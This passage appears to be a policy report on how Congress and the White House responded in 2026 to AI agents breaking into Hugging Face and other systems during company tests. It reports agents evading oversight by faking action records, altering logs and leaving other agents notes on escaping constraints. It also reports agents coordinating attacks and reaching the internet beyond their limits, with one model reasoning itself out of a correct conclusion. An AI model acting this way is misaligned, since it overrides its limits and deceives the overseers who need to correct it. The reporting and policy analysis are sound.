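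In Question 15, the members asked OpenAI to describe every case like one reported by Reuters, in which an agent had left notes on how other agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. Leaving advice for later models would be more worrying than breaking into a company to cheat on a test, because it could weaken OpenAI's control over systems it has not yet built. The members' final question was "What does OpenAI still not know about the Hugging Face incident?"

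Question 22 was about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy Sanders quoted. The members wrote that in February OpenAI had released a model it rated as high risk for cybersecurity without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework prescribed. OpenAI had justified this by saying the model could not act independently over long periods, although it had admitted that it lacked robust tests for that ability. The members asked what the company would do now that its models had clearly shown that ability. They used the framework more carefully than Sanders did, because they identified a specific safeguard, a specific release and the company's stated reason for the exception.

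Two of the members' questions related to Sanders' call for a pause. Altman had said on a podcast that OpenAI "paused training" after it detected the break-in, and the members asked which models this covered and why the company thought it safe to resume. OpenAI partly answered this in public on 18 August, when it described its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. The members also asked both OpenAI and Anthropic whether they would keep pursuing AI that could improve itself before they had adequate safeguards. That question implies that this research should perhaps wait, but it doesn't ask either company to stop developing AI.

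Many of the questions to Amodei match those to Altman. The rest, in the letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office, are about Anthropic's report: whether Anthropic had checked the test environment that Irregular supplied, why Irregular had not noticed the attacks, how Claude had "tried and failed" to obtain real money, and how close it had come.

In question 16, the members challenged Anthropic's claim that the incidents were operational failures and not alignment failures. The claim depended on the models having sincerely believed that they were in a simulation, and the published evidence for that belief was the reasoning the models had written out as they worked. But Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The members therefore asked "what makes a transcript-only inference strong enough to carry the classification?" and suggested other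 tests, such as examining the model's internal activity or rerunning the scenario with details changed. The answer matters because a better-sealed test environment would not be enough if the models had known that their targets were real.

### The replies and Casar's follow-up

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the deadline. OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August, according to Casar's follow-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates OpenAI's reply to 2 September, but that was the day Casar responded. Neither company released its logs.

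Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI was developing ways to shut down AI systems automatically, would monitor its models' actions more closely, and had made it harder for the models to reach the internet during tests. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had already described the shutdown work publicly. For the time being, automated alerts went to researchers and security engineers, who had to pause the activity themselves unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

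For much of the rest, OpenAI referred the members to material it or others had already published, including a conference presentation, its own report of 26 August, and the findings of METR and Redwood Research. Rep. Greg Casar called this "insufficient" in a follow-up his office released on 2 September. He objected that OpenAI had chosen the investigators itself and given them six days of supervised access. They had not seen everything the models produced and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the trouble had started in May.

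According to Casar's summary of the published reports, about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised on OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs to avoid detection, and none alerted a human. They first got past OpenAI's barrier to the internet on 26 May. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and OpenAI let the tests continue both times.

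The House members can take little credit for those findings, because OpenAI had brought in METR and Redwood Research before they wrote. Their letter is better judged by how OpenAI handled the questions that no one else had made it answer. Casar listed nine areas that OpenAI had left open. The company had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, though a footnote mentioned earlier cases in May and June. It had not confirmed or denied that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. It also had not said how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework before the test began, or whether it had told any government agency about the incident.

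Anthropic had met the deadline, but Rep. Greg Casar wrote in the second follow-up from his office that it had not fully answered most of the questions. The biggest gap was again the question of how often its models had acted outside their limits in the past year. Casar also drew on what Anthropic had disclosed. The company had begun reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and he saw nothing in the reply to suggest that it would otherwise have found the attacks. Anthropic had also written that one model, Mythos 5, correctly recognised that its action would be a real attack if the environment were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

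That passage bears directly on question 16. Casar read it as a model reaching a correct conclusion and then reasoning itself out of it, the possibility he had asked Anthropic to rule out. The company said it had run further experiments on what the models believed, but it gave few results. Until it publishes the results, its claim that these were operational failures rests on the kind of evidence its own researchers have warned about.

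Some of Casar's complaints are stronger than others. The logs might contain stolen credentials or details of unpatched security flaws, so a company could reasonably refuse to publish them in full, though it could offer an edited version or show them to Congress in private. He also faulted both companies for not committing to safeguards that would guarantee against a recurrence, which no company could honestly promise. But security concerns do not explain why the companies would not give a count of past incidents, and even answering that they did not know would have been informative.

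Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full. He signed these letters alone, and in the one to Anthropic he went further than the group had in August by asking whether the company would hold back large training runs or releases until METR had finished reviewing its incidents. He cited OpenAI's decision to hold its own largest run as the example to follow, but OpenAI had already restarted that run on 28 August.

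Neither company seems to have publicly given a fuller answer by the September deadline. When 20 House Democrats led by Casar wrote to Altman again on 29 October, they were still criticising the August reply. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they set another deadline of 13 November, ten days after the election.

The October letter mainly concerned three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company. The members also wrote that OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and they asked the company to continue the pause until there was independent oversight. This request brought them closer to Sanders' position, but it was narrower than his demand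 because it applied to one company's most advanced systems and set a condition for resuming.

Citing the New York Times, the members also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The August reply left this out, although question 6 of the August letter was whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident.

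### What an oath and a subpoena would add

OpenAI could leave out the warnings without legal penalty because it was answering a letter from members who had no power to compel a reply. A witness who knowingly lies under oath to a congressional committee about something material commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison. Another federal law, with the same maximum sentence, punishes false statements to Congress even without an oath. But it applies to investigations only if they are conducted under the authority of a committee or another congressional body, so it probably does not cover a company's answers to individual members. Legally, moving from a letter to a committee investigation therefore matters more than the oath.

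Neither law requires a witness to volunteer anything. The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that an answer that is literally true but misleading is not perjury, and that the questioner has to press for a clear one. That is easier at a hearing than by letter. A member could ask Altman whether any employee had warned him, and repeat the question until he said yes, no or that he did not remember. Casar waited three weeks for OpenAI's reply to his letter and then had to write again. But House members usually get only five minutes each at a hearing, and witnesses know how to use up the time.

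A committee could respond to the companies' refusal to hand over records by subpoenaing the logs, any records of past incidents and any written warnings from staff. The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination allows an executive who fears prosecution to decline to answer questions, but it does not cover companies, which would have to produce their documents.

Committees usually request testimony or information before they compel it. In November 2025 the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, Andrew Garbarino, invited Amodei to testify about Chinese hackers' use of Claude, as Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) reported. In May 2026 James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee, on which Casar sits, asked Altman for a briefing and documents about possible conflicts of interest at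 OpenAI. Comer (2026) reminded him that the committee may investigate "any matter" at "any time". Both were requests, but a company that ignores a committee chair risks a subpoena, which Casar could not threaten.

Even a subpoena does not guarantee quick answers. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI, but Katherine Robertson, a state official, complained that the company had not turned over everything the state wanted (Knowles, *Katherine Robertson*, 18 September 2026). If a witness defies a House subpoena, the full House can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case for prosecution. The offence carries up to a year in jail, and two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months for it in 2024. But the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. The House can instead sue to enforce the subpoena, but the lawsuit may take longer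 than the two years a Congress lasts.

Testimony can also have no effect on the law. Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 and recommended a federal agency to license the most powerful AI models. Congress did not create one. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 he told lawmakers to fund AI testing rather than require approval for new models.

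## How Speaker Johnson and the White House responded

Altman gave lawmakers that advice on 3 June, during a visit to Washington in which he also met Speaker Johnson. Johnson told CNBC that they had a "very good, productive meeting" and discussed what a "light touch" framework for AI should look like, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Altman seems not to have described the conversation publicly, but the same week his company, OpenAI, argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the federal government had abilities no private company could match, including access to classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence.

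This approach suited Johnson. If companies voluntarily let the government test their models, Congress has to provide money and staff but write few rules. The Next Web pointed out that by the time Casar asked Johnson for hearings in August, the Speaker had already met one of the proposed witnesses in private.

### The case for light regulation

Republican leaders supported some legislation on AI. On 20 March Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and three committee chairmen promised to act on a legislative framework that the Trump administration had released that day. They gave beating China as one reason for Congress to act (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). Four days later Johnson told a technology forum that America would win the AI race if industry became a "patriotic partner" and government resisted "the siren song of control" (Elkind,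 *Johnson says US will win AI race*, 2026).

The law they had in mind would have restricted the states as well as the companies. On the day he met Altman, Johnson said House Republicans would soon release a framework that "does not over-regulate and stifle innovation", according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026). The law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* explained that this framework, drafted by Obernolte and Trahan, would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and longer only if Congress renewed the provision.

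The best argument for leaving safety mainly to the companies and the executive branch is that Congress is slow. Johnson set up a bipartisan House task force on AI in February 2024, and it took most of that year to publish its recommendations. By September 2026, according to his remarks in *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2026), the leading laboratories had moved so far ahead that much of this work was obsolete. This was partly an excuse for having passed nothing, but Congress's slowness is a real problem. If it had written the tests of 2024 into law, it would have needed new majorities to update them. Security agencies can revise a test much faster, and can base it on secret knowledge of how real attacks work. Companies can also move quickly. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra within days of worrying results, though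 no law required it to.

Johnson's other main argument was about China. He told NBC in September that the country needed guardrails but that losing its lead to China would threaten national security. That is a serious objection to Sanders' pause but a weak one to what Casar wanted, because a chief executive can testify for a day without delaying any research.

### The June executive order

On 2 June, the day before Altman met with Johnson, Trump signed an executive order that was the administration's alternative to a law. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after the White House had invited top AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

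The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for examining new models. They had to develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

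The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company could ask the government whether a model still in development was likely to be covered. If so, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners would use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners receive the model, not before its full release as The Next Web described, so officials could see a model well before the public did.

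Trump ruled out using these provisions to require a licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. A company could therefore decline to take part without breaking the order, and a later president could revoke the arrangement. But it gave the government a way to examine powerful models within months, without needing 60 votes in the Senate.

The system was poorly suited to incidents like the one that followed in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The order ties the period of government access to a model's release, so OpenAI did not have to consult officials earlier, though it could have. The classified test also measures what a model can do in a cyberattack, not whether its makers can keep it under control.

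Outsiders could not easily judge how the framework worked in practice. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the rules for the most advanced models. Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. The details of a cyberattack test could help an attacker, so there is good reason to classify them. That reason applies much less to the procedure a company has to follow. Smaller developers need to know the procedure, and Congress needs to see it to decide whether a law is necessary.

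Republican leaders wanted a "light touch" from Congress, but the administration was also willing to use compulsion. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

### The letter asking Johnson to cancel the recess

Johnson did not respond publicly to Casar's request when it arrived, and his spokesman had not answered questions about it when MeriTalk published its report. The House came back on 31 August, and Republican leaders soon denied rumours that they would send members home early. They said they needed the time for unfinished work, which included the annual defence policy bill but not AI safety, according to *House Republicans may stick around* (Wu, 2026).

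In the second week of September, current and former Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. On 11 September, Axios obtained a letter that Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, had drafted to Johnson. It asked him to bring the House back "immediately" and keep it in session until Congress advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". The House was due to meet for only one more week before a break until 9 November, six days after the election.

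Three other Democrats had signed by then: George Whitesides and Ted Lieu of California, and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Solender (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Liccardo was still collecting signatures. Liccardo and his colleagues pointed to proposals that already had Republican sponsors, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Trahan and Obernolte to create national rules for developing and releasing new models. The group did not ask for a pause or insist on a particular bill.

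Johnson's spokesperson gave Axios no comment, but Johnson responded on television two days later. On CNN he said the country should "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium". He argued that AI companies could stop work whenever they liked, and he wanted their leaders to take responsibility for safety. On NBC he said he would recall the House and schedule a vote "if we had a solution". He also suggested a meeting between Trump, members of Congress and the heads of the companies, according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026).

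Liccardo had not asked for a moratorium, so Johnson was partly answering a different demand. Johnson also told CNN that the companies had "no consensus" on guardrails and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. The four biggest laboratories had just endorsed slowing development, which Amodei had proposed in an essay on 12 September. But Johnson could fairly say that they had not agreed on who tests a model or what should happen if it fails.

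Johnson was right that companies could halt at any time, but he left out their fear that rivals would carry on. A law could remove that fear about rivals in the United States.

Johnson's offer to act once there was a solution left others to find one, even though he and his committee chairmen controlled the hearings and votes through which the House normally turns a rough proposal into one that can pass. "We have legislative proposals ready," Trahan said on 16 September. The proposals were at least ready for debate, but nobody had shown that any of them could pass the Senate.

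According to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026), Liccardo sent the letter that day with 107 signatures, all from House Democrats. About half of the House Democrats signed it, compared with the 19 who had signed Casar's letter to Johnson five weeks earlier. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had told ABC on 13 September that Congress should take "decisive action now so that we can slow down", and he and his deputies held an event to press the case on 17 September.

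No Republicans signed the letter, but that is weak evidence that none of them wanted a vote. Signing would have meant rebuking their own Speaker seven weeks before an election, in a letter that called Congress "unserious". For Democrats, the letter was useful in the campaign whatever Johnson decided. If he refused, they could accuse him of closing the House during an emergency, as Liccardo did with the line "The American people need action, not vacation".

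Johnson signalled on 16 September that the recess would go ahead. It was due to begin the next day.

### The White House meeting of 29 September

Johnson got his meeting on 29 September, when he and Trump had lunch at the White House with more than a dozen technology executives, including Amodei, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. In an interview before the lunch, quoted in Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026), Johnson was asked whether new guardrails would be compulsory. "I hope it's voluntary," he said. He thought the companies could see "the handwriting on the wall" and wanted to reassure investors and the public.

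The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord covers advanced AI generally and not only systems that would surpass humans.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works and the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should then test the controls, and a committee of independent board members should receive reports from everyone involved.

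These checks address real failures. OpenAI's security systems had twice flagged suspicious activity before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company let the tests continue. A separate team with a duty to follow up such warnings might have stopped the tests. But a company that ignores its own team faces no automatic penalty. The accord created no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, but Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted that the pact left questions about enforcement.

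When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." That day's news gave reasons to want more than trust in their character. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company with that much to gain from rapid growth may sincerely want to be careful and still put off a costly safety check.

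According to Mascellino, the signatories accepted that the same steps might one day be required by law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

Johnson stayed closer to Sacks. He said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue assessing and deliberating, but he did not commit to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). In March he had signed a statement that Congress "must take action", but six months later, after several security incidents, he was asking less of Congress.

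### Whether a House committee questioned a chief executive

No House committee appears to have held a hearing with the chief executive of a major AI company between 10 August and the election. The House was in recess for the first three weeks of that period and the last seven, which left less than three weeks of normal business. Committees can hold hearings during a recess, but it is less convenient.

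The closest thing to such a hearing took place in the first week of June, before the companies disclosed their incidents. A Homeland Security subcommittee heard from a vice president of Google's threat intelligence group and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded. The hearing, described in the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2026), was about AI and cybersecurity in general.

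At the 29 September meeting, Johnson heard several of the executives discuss safety together, which gave him some of what a hearing could have provided. But they spoke in private and not under oath, and nobody there had Casar's list of questions or any reason to press a chief executive who avoided a question.

### House Republicans who wanted more

Nathaniel Moran of Texas differed most clearly from his leaders. The AI Kill Switch Act, his bill with Lieu, would let the government slow, suspend or shut down a dangerous model. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026). The bill would give the government much more control than Johnson was willing to consider, though it would stop a particular dangerous model and not AI development as a whole.

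Anna Paulina Luna of Florida may have gone further on the recess. Solender wrote that members of both parties had proposed steps as drastic as Liccardo's that week, and linked to a post by Luna as an example. Luna did not sign Liccardo's letter.

Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity, joined Ramirez, its senior Democrat, in asking Altman for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). They asked how the models had got around their safeguards and why OpenAI had not noticed sooner. The request carried more weight than Casar's letters because Ogles was a chairman.

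Obernolte was less clearly a dissenter. He wanted a federal law sooner than Johnson seemed to by September, but he had led the House Republicans' work on a national framework, which Johnson had praised in June. His sharpest disagreement was with the administration, over too much government power. On 18 June he and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, joined Liccardo and Lieu in asking the Commerce Department to explain its legal authority for the export controls on Anthropic's models and the technical evaluations behind them. The four worried that the controls would set a precedent for regulating advanced AI, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). A law with published criteria would have met that objection and given companies a clearer idea of when the government might step in.

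## Whether the Senate ignored Sanders

Two days after Sanders wrote to the companies, Alex Galbraith argued in a Salon commentary that senators were ignoring Sanders' warnings about AI. Galbraith opens by comparing Sanders to Helaena Targaryen, a seer in the television drama *House of the Dragon* whose family ignores her predictions, but the comparison is not evidence of what senators did.

It was also too early to tell. On 12 August the Senate was in recess, and Sanders had addressed his letter to three companies without asking other senators to do anything. But he had been making the same complaint for months. He wrote in his op-ed *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that AI was getting "far too little discussion in Congress". At his April panel on extinction risk, he supported the complaint by citing a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics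 and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. The Senate's record over the whole year is therefore a fairer test of Galbraith's claim.

### Votes, hearings and supporters

Galbraith was right about formal action. Sanders' data centre moratorium had not advanced beyond introduction, and no Senate committee appears to have held a hearing on it. His call for an AI pause was not yet a bill, so the Senate had nothing to vote on. He announced a bill only on 3 September, in his office's release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

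Sanders also had little visible support from other senators. He had signed the August letter alone, and the partners he announced for the moratorium and the September bill, Ocasio-Cortez and Casar, both sat in the House. He may not have asked other senators to sign the letter, so his lone signature does not prove that they refused.

Senators were not necessarily ignoring AI. Axios pointed out in September that Congress had held many hearings, briefings and roundtables on the subject, and that members had introduced many bills. Most of those bills had not become law either.

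### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on advanced AI

Josh Hawley of Missouri was the Republican senator whose concerns came closest to Sanders'. On 29 September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would create a programme in the Department of Energy to assess the risks of advanced AI. Developers would have to give the department information about a system before deploying it, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025).

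Under the bill, a developer that broke the rules could face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. Publishing a model as open source would count as deploying it, so a company could not avoid the rules by giving its model away.

Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. It is modest compared with an AI pause, because companies could keep developing new systems, but it is much stricter than Trump's June order, which companies could decline to follow. Its ban on deploying unassessed systems would not by itself have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. The bill might still have helped officials spot the danger, since its rules would also apply to anyone who starts a training run for an advanced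 system.

The bill has made almost no progress. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became its second cosponsor on 19 March 2026. In June it was still in the Commerce Committee, where only one of the 28 members had cosponsored it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. There is no sign that it has moved since. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, decides whether it gets a hearing.

Hawley belonged to the majority, asked for less than Sanders and had been trying for longer, but his bill got no further than the data centre moratorium. That suggests Sanders' politics were not the only obstacle. Few senators were ready to put strict federal controls on AI companies, whoever proposed them.

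Hawley also put pressure on OpenAI through the Senate's disaster management subcommittee, which he chairs. In September he wrote to Altman about the subcommittee's plans to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that Hawley asked 16 questions, set a deadline of 1 October and called the company's conduct "reckless". Like Ogles' request in the House, the letter came from a chairman, but it did not amount to support for a pause.

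### The bills to protect children

Senators agreed much more readily about children. Hawley and Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, were lead sponsors of the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from offering minors AI companions, chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. It would also require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office.

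The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*. Britt said she hoped both parties' leaders would quickly help it through the full Senate, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The committee formally reported the bill on 11 May, which made it available for a floor vote, but the Senate does not appear to have held one. Privacy advocates have criticised the bill's age checks.

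Sanders did not always use the common ground he had with his colleagues on AI. *S. 3062* (2025), the GUARD Act, lists seven Republican and 13 Democratic sponsors. Vermont's other senator, Peter Welch, is among them, but Sanders is not, although he had spoken about AI's effects on children in his February floor speech.

Cruz also introduced the CHATBOT Act, with the Republican John Curtis and the Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff. It would give parents control over how their children use chatbots, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*. On 5 August, his committee voted unanimously to send the Kids Online Safety Act to the Senate floor, as Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. It was one of four children's safety measures the committee approved that day, some of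 which covered chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with the House, whose own package several senators had called "toothless".

Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves after using chatbots watched the Judiciary Committee vote on the GUARD Act. Senators could vote for these bills to address harm that particular families had already suffered, without deciding whether AI might one day escape human control. Their support is therefore weak evidence of how they would vote on a pause.

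### Cruz's attempt to bar state AI laws

Cruz's main effort on AI in 2025 was to limit regulation. He wanted Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a large tax and spending measure, to put states' federal broadband money at risk if they regulated AI. One critic said the provision would hold that money "hostage". The Texas Tribune (2025) named Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as the provision's most ardent Republican opponents.

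On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Cruz, whose plan it was, also voted to remove it after losing the argument. The vote did not show that 99 senators wanted strict rules for AI, because a senator could vote to protect the states' powers, or a particular law in their home state, and still oppose federal regulation. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, written in June 2026, found that Republicans clearly preferred light regulation, with Hawley a prominent exception.

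The dispute continued after the vote. *AI regulation delays plague Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported that Trump planned an executive order against state AI laws that December, although the Montana Republican Steve Daines said he would "rather see Congress sort this out". Trump signed the order, but it could not repeal state laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative framework, and within a week Republicans were publicly disagreeing about AI's effects on children and voters. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) found new momentum for a federal law but "no roadmap" for passing one.

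By August even Blackburn was trying to restrain state AI bills, as part of a package that also covered children's safety. She wanted an agreement by the end of the year, when she was due to leave the Senate. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reported that Trump and Cruz seemed reluctant to back her package. States meanwhile continued to legislate. LaCasse reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law under which independent organisations will assess the risks of new advanced models, and another creating a register of AI auditors.

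### The bill that Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were negotiating

By the summer of 2026 Cruz was willing to consider some federal safety rules. He was negotiating a bill on advanced AI with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Thune, the majority leader. They were close to proposing it in late July, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to block companies' activities, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relayed a report by Punchbowl News.

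The talks gained urgency in September, when Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI might kill everyone, and wrote that a pause could be a solution. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who thought the senators' bill was the only one with a chance before 2027. This was more hopeful than Semafor's June article, *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, which said the prospects of passing any AI bill that year were shrinking by the day.

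LaCasse wrote that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. The resignation may have revived the talks, but neither it nor Sanders' August letter started them, because the senators had already nearly agreed in July.

The negotiations are the best evidence against Galbraith's claim if "ignored" means that senators paid no attention to dangerous AI. With Thune and Klobuchar behind it, a bill could plausibly have reached the 60 votes it would need. But Cruz said the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", a narrower concern than Sanders'. Such a law could make it harder to use AI to build a weapon but do little about a model that breaks out of its test environment.

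Even in this form, the bill was a difficult compromise. On 14 September, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was its strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared it would let the industry police itself. The bill could not become law before the election because the House was leaving on 17 September and would not return until afterwards.

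| Proposal | Lead senators | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders | Introduced March 2026; no further progress by August |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Still in the Commerce Committee in June 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal, Britt | Ready for a Senate vote since 11 May 2026 |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Blackburn, Blumenthal | Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August 2026 |
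| Bill on catastrophic AI risks | Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune | Under negotiation in mid-September 2026 |

Some Democrats worried that the government would restrict AI too heavily. That summer a group of Democratic senators asked the Trump administration to explain its policy on "limiting access to advanced AI models", after the administration's intervention led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* reported that they wanted to protect national security while preserving American leadership in AI. A senator could hold that view and still favour safety rules, but it was very different from asking the companies to stop.

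### Republicans who had heard the warnings and rejected them

Some Republicans had noticed Sanders. At a Capitol Hill event on 22 April, Bernie Moreno of Ohio complained that Sanders wanted to ban AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Moreno appeared with fellow Republican senators Daines, Tim Sheehy and Cynthia Lummis. The emerging consensus there was that the federal government should prevent state regulation and adopt a national policy that encouraged AI development.

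Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports why others dismissed the industry's warnings. It appeared on 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Cruz saw "rent-seeking", an attempt to profit from favourable rules instead of better products. He thought giant companies were asking for government control to keep out new competitors. Rick Scott of Florida said businesses had asked him for regulation for the same reason when he was governor.

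Their suspicion is reasonable for some of what the companies proposed. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that OpenAI had just asked Congress for mandatory safety rules built around requirements it says it already meets. Such rules could burden a smaller rival while changing little for OpenAI. But the suspicion does not explain why Coxon would give up a job at Anthropic, and it applies poorly to Sanders' pause. A pause might protect the leading companies by stopping their rivals from catching up, but it would also stop the leaders from building the products they most wanted to sell.

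Scott also argued that people with families should not build something that would kill them. He meant to cast doubt on whether the builders believed their own warnings, but his argument, taken literally, is close to Sanders' position. Ted Budd of North Carolina opposed a slowdown because China was not slowing down, though he wanted companies to focus their engineering on safety.

This evidence suggests that these senators rejected Sanders' call for a pause rather than ignored it. More publicity might win over senators who had not been paying attention, but to win over Cruz and Budd he would have to answer their objections.

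### The briefing on 16 September

On 16 September, two days after the Senate returned, Sanders made his case to colleagues at a private briefing. He had invited senators of both parties to the session, scheduled for 4 to 5 p.m., in a letter that Axios obtained. "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue," he wrote.

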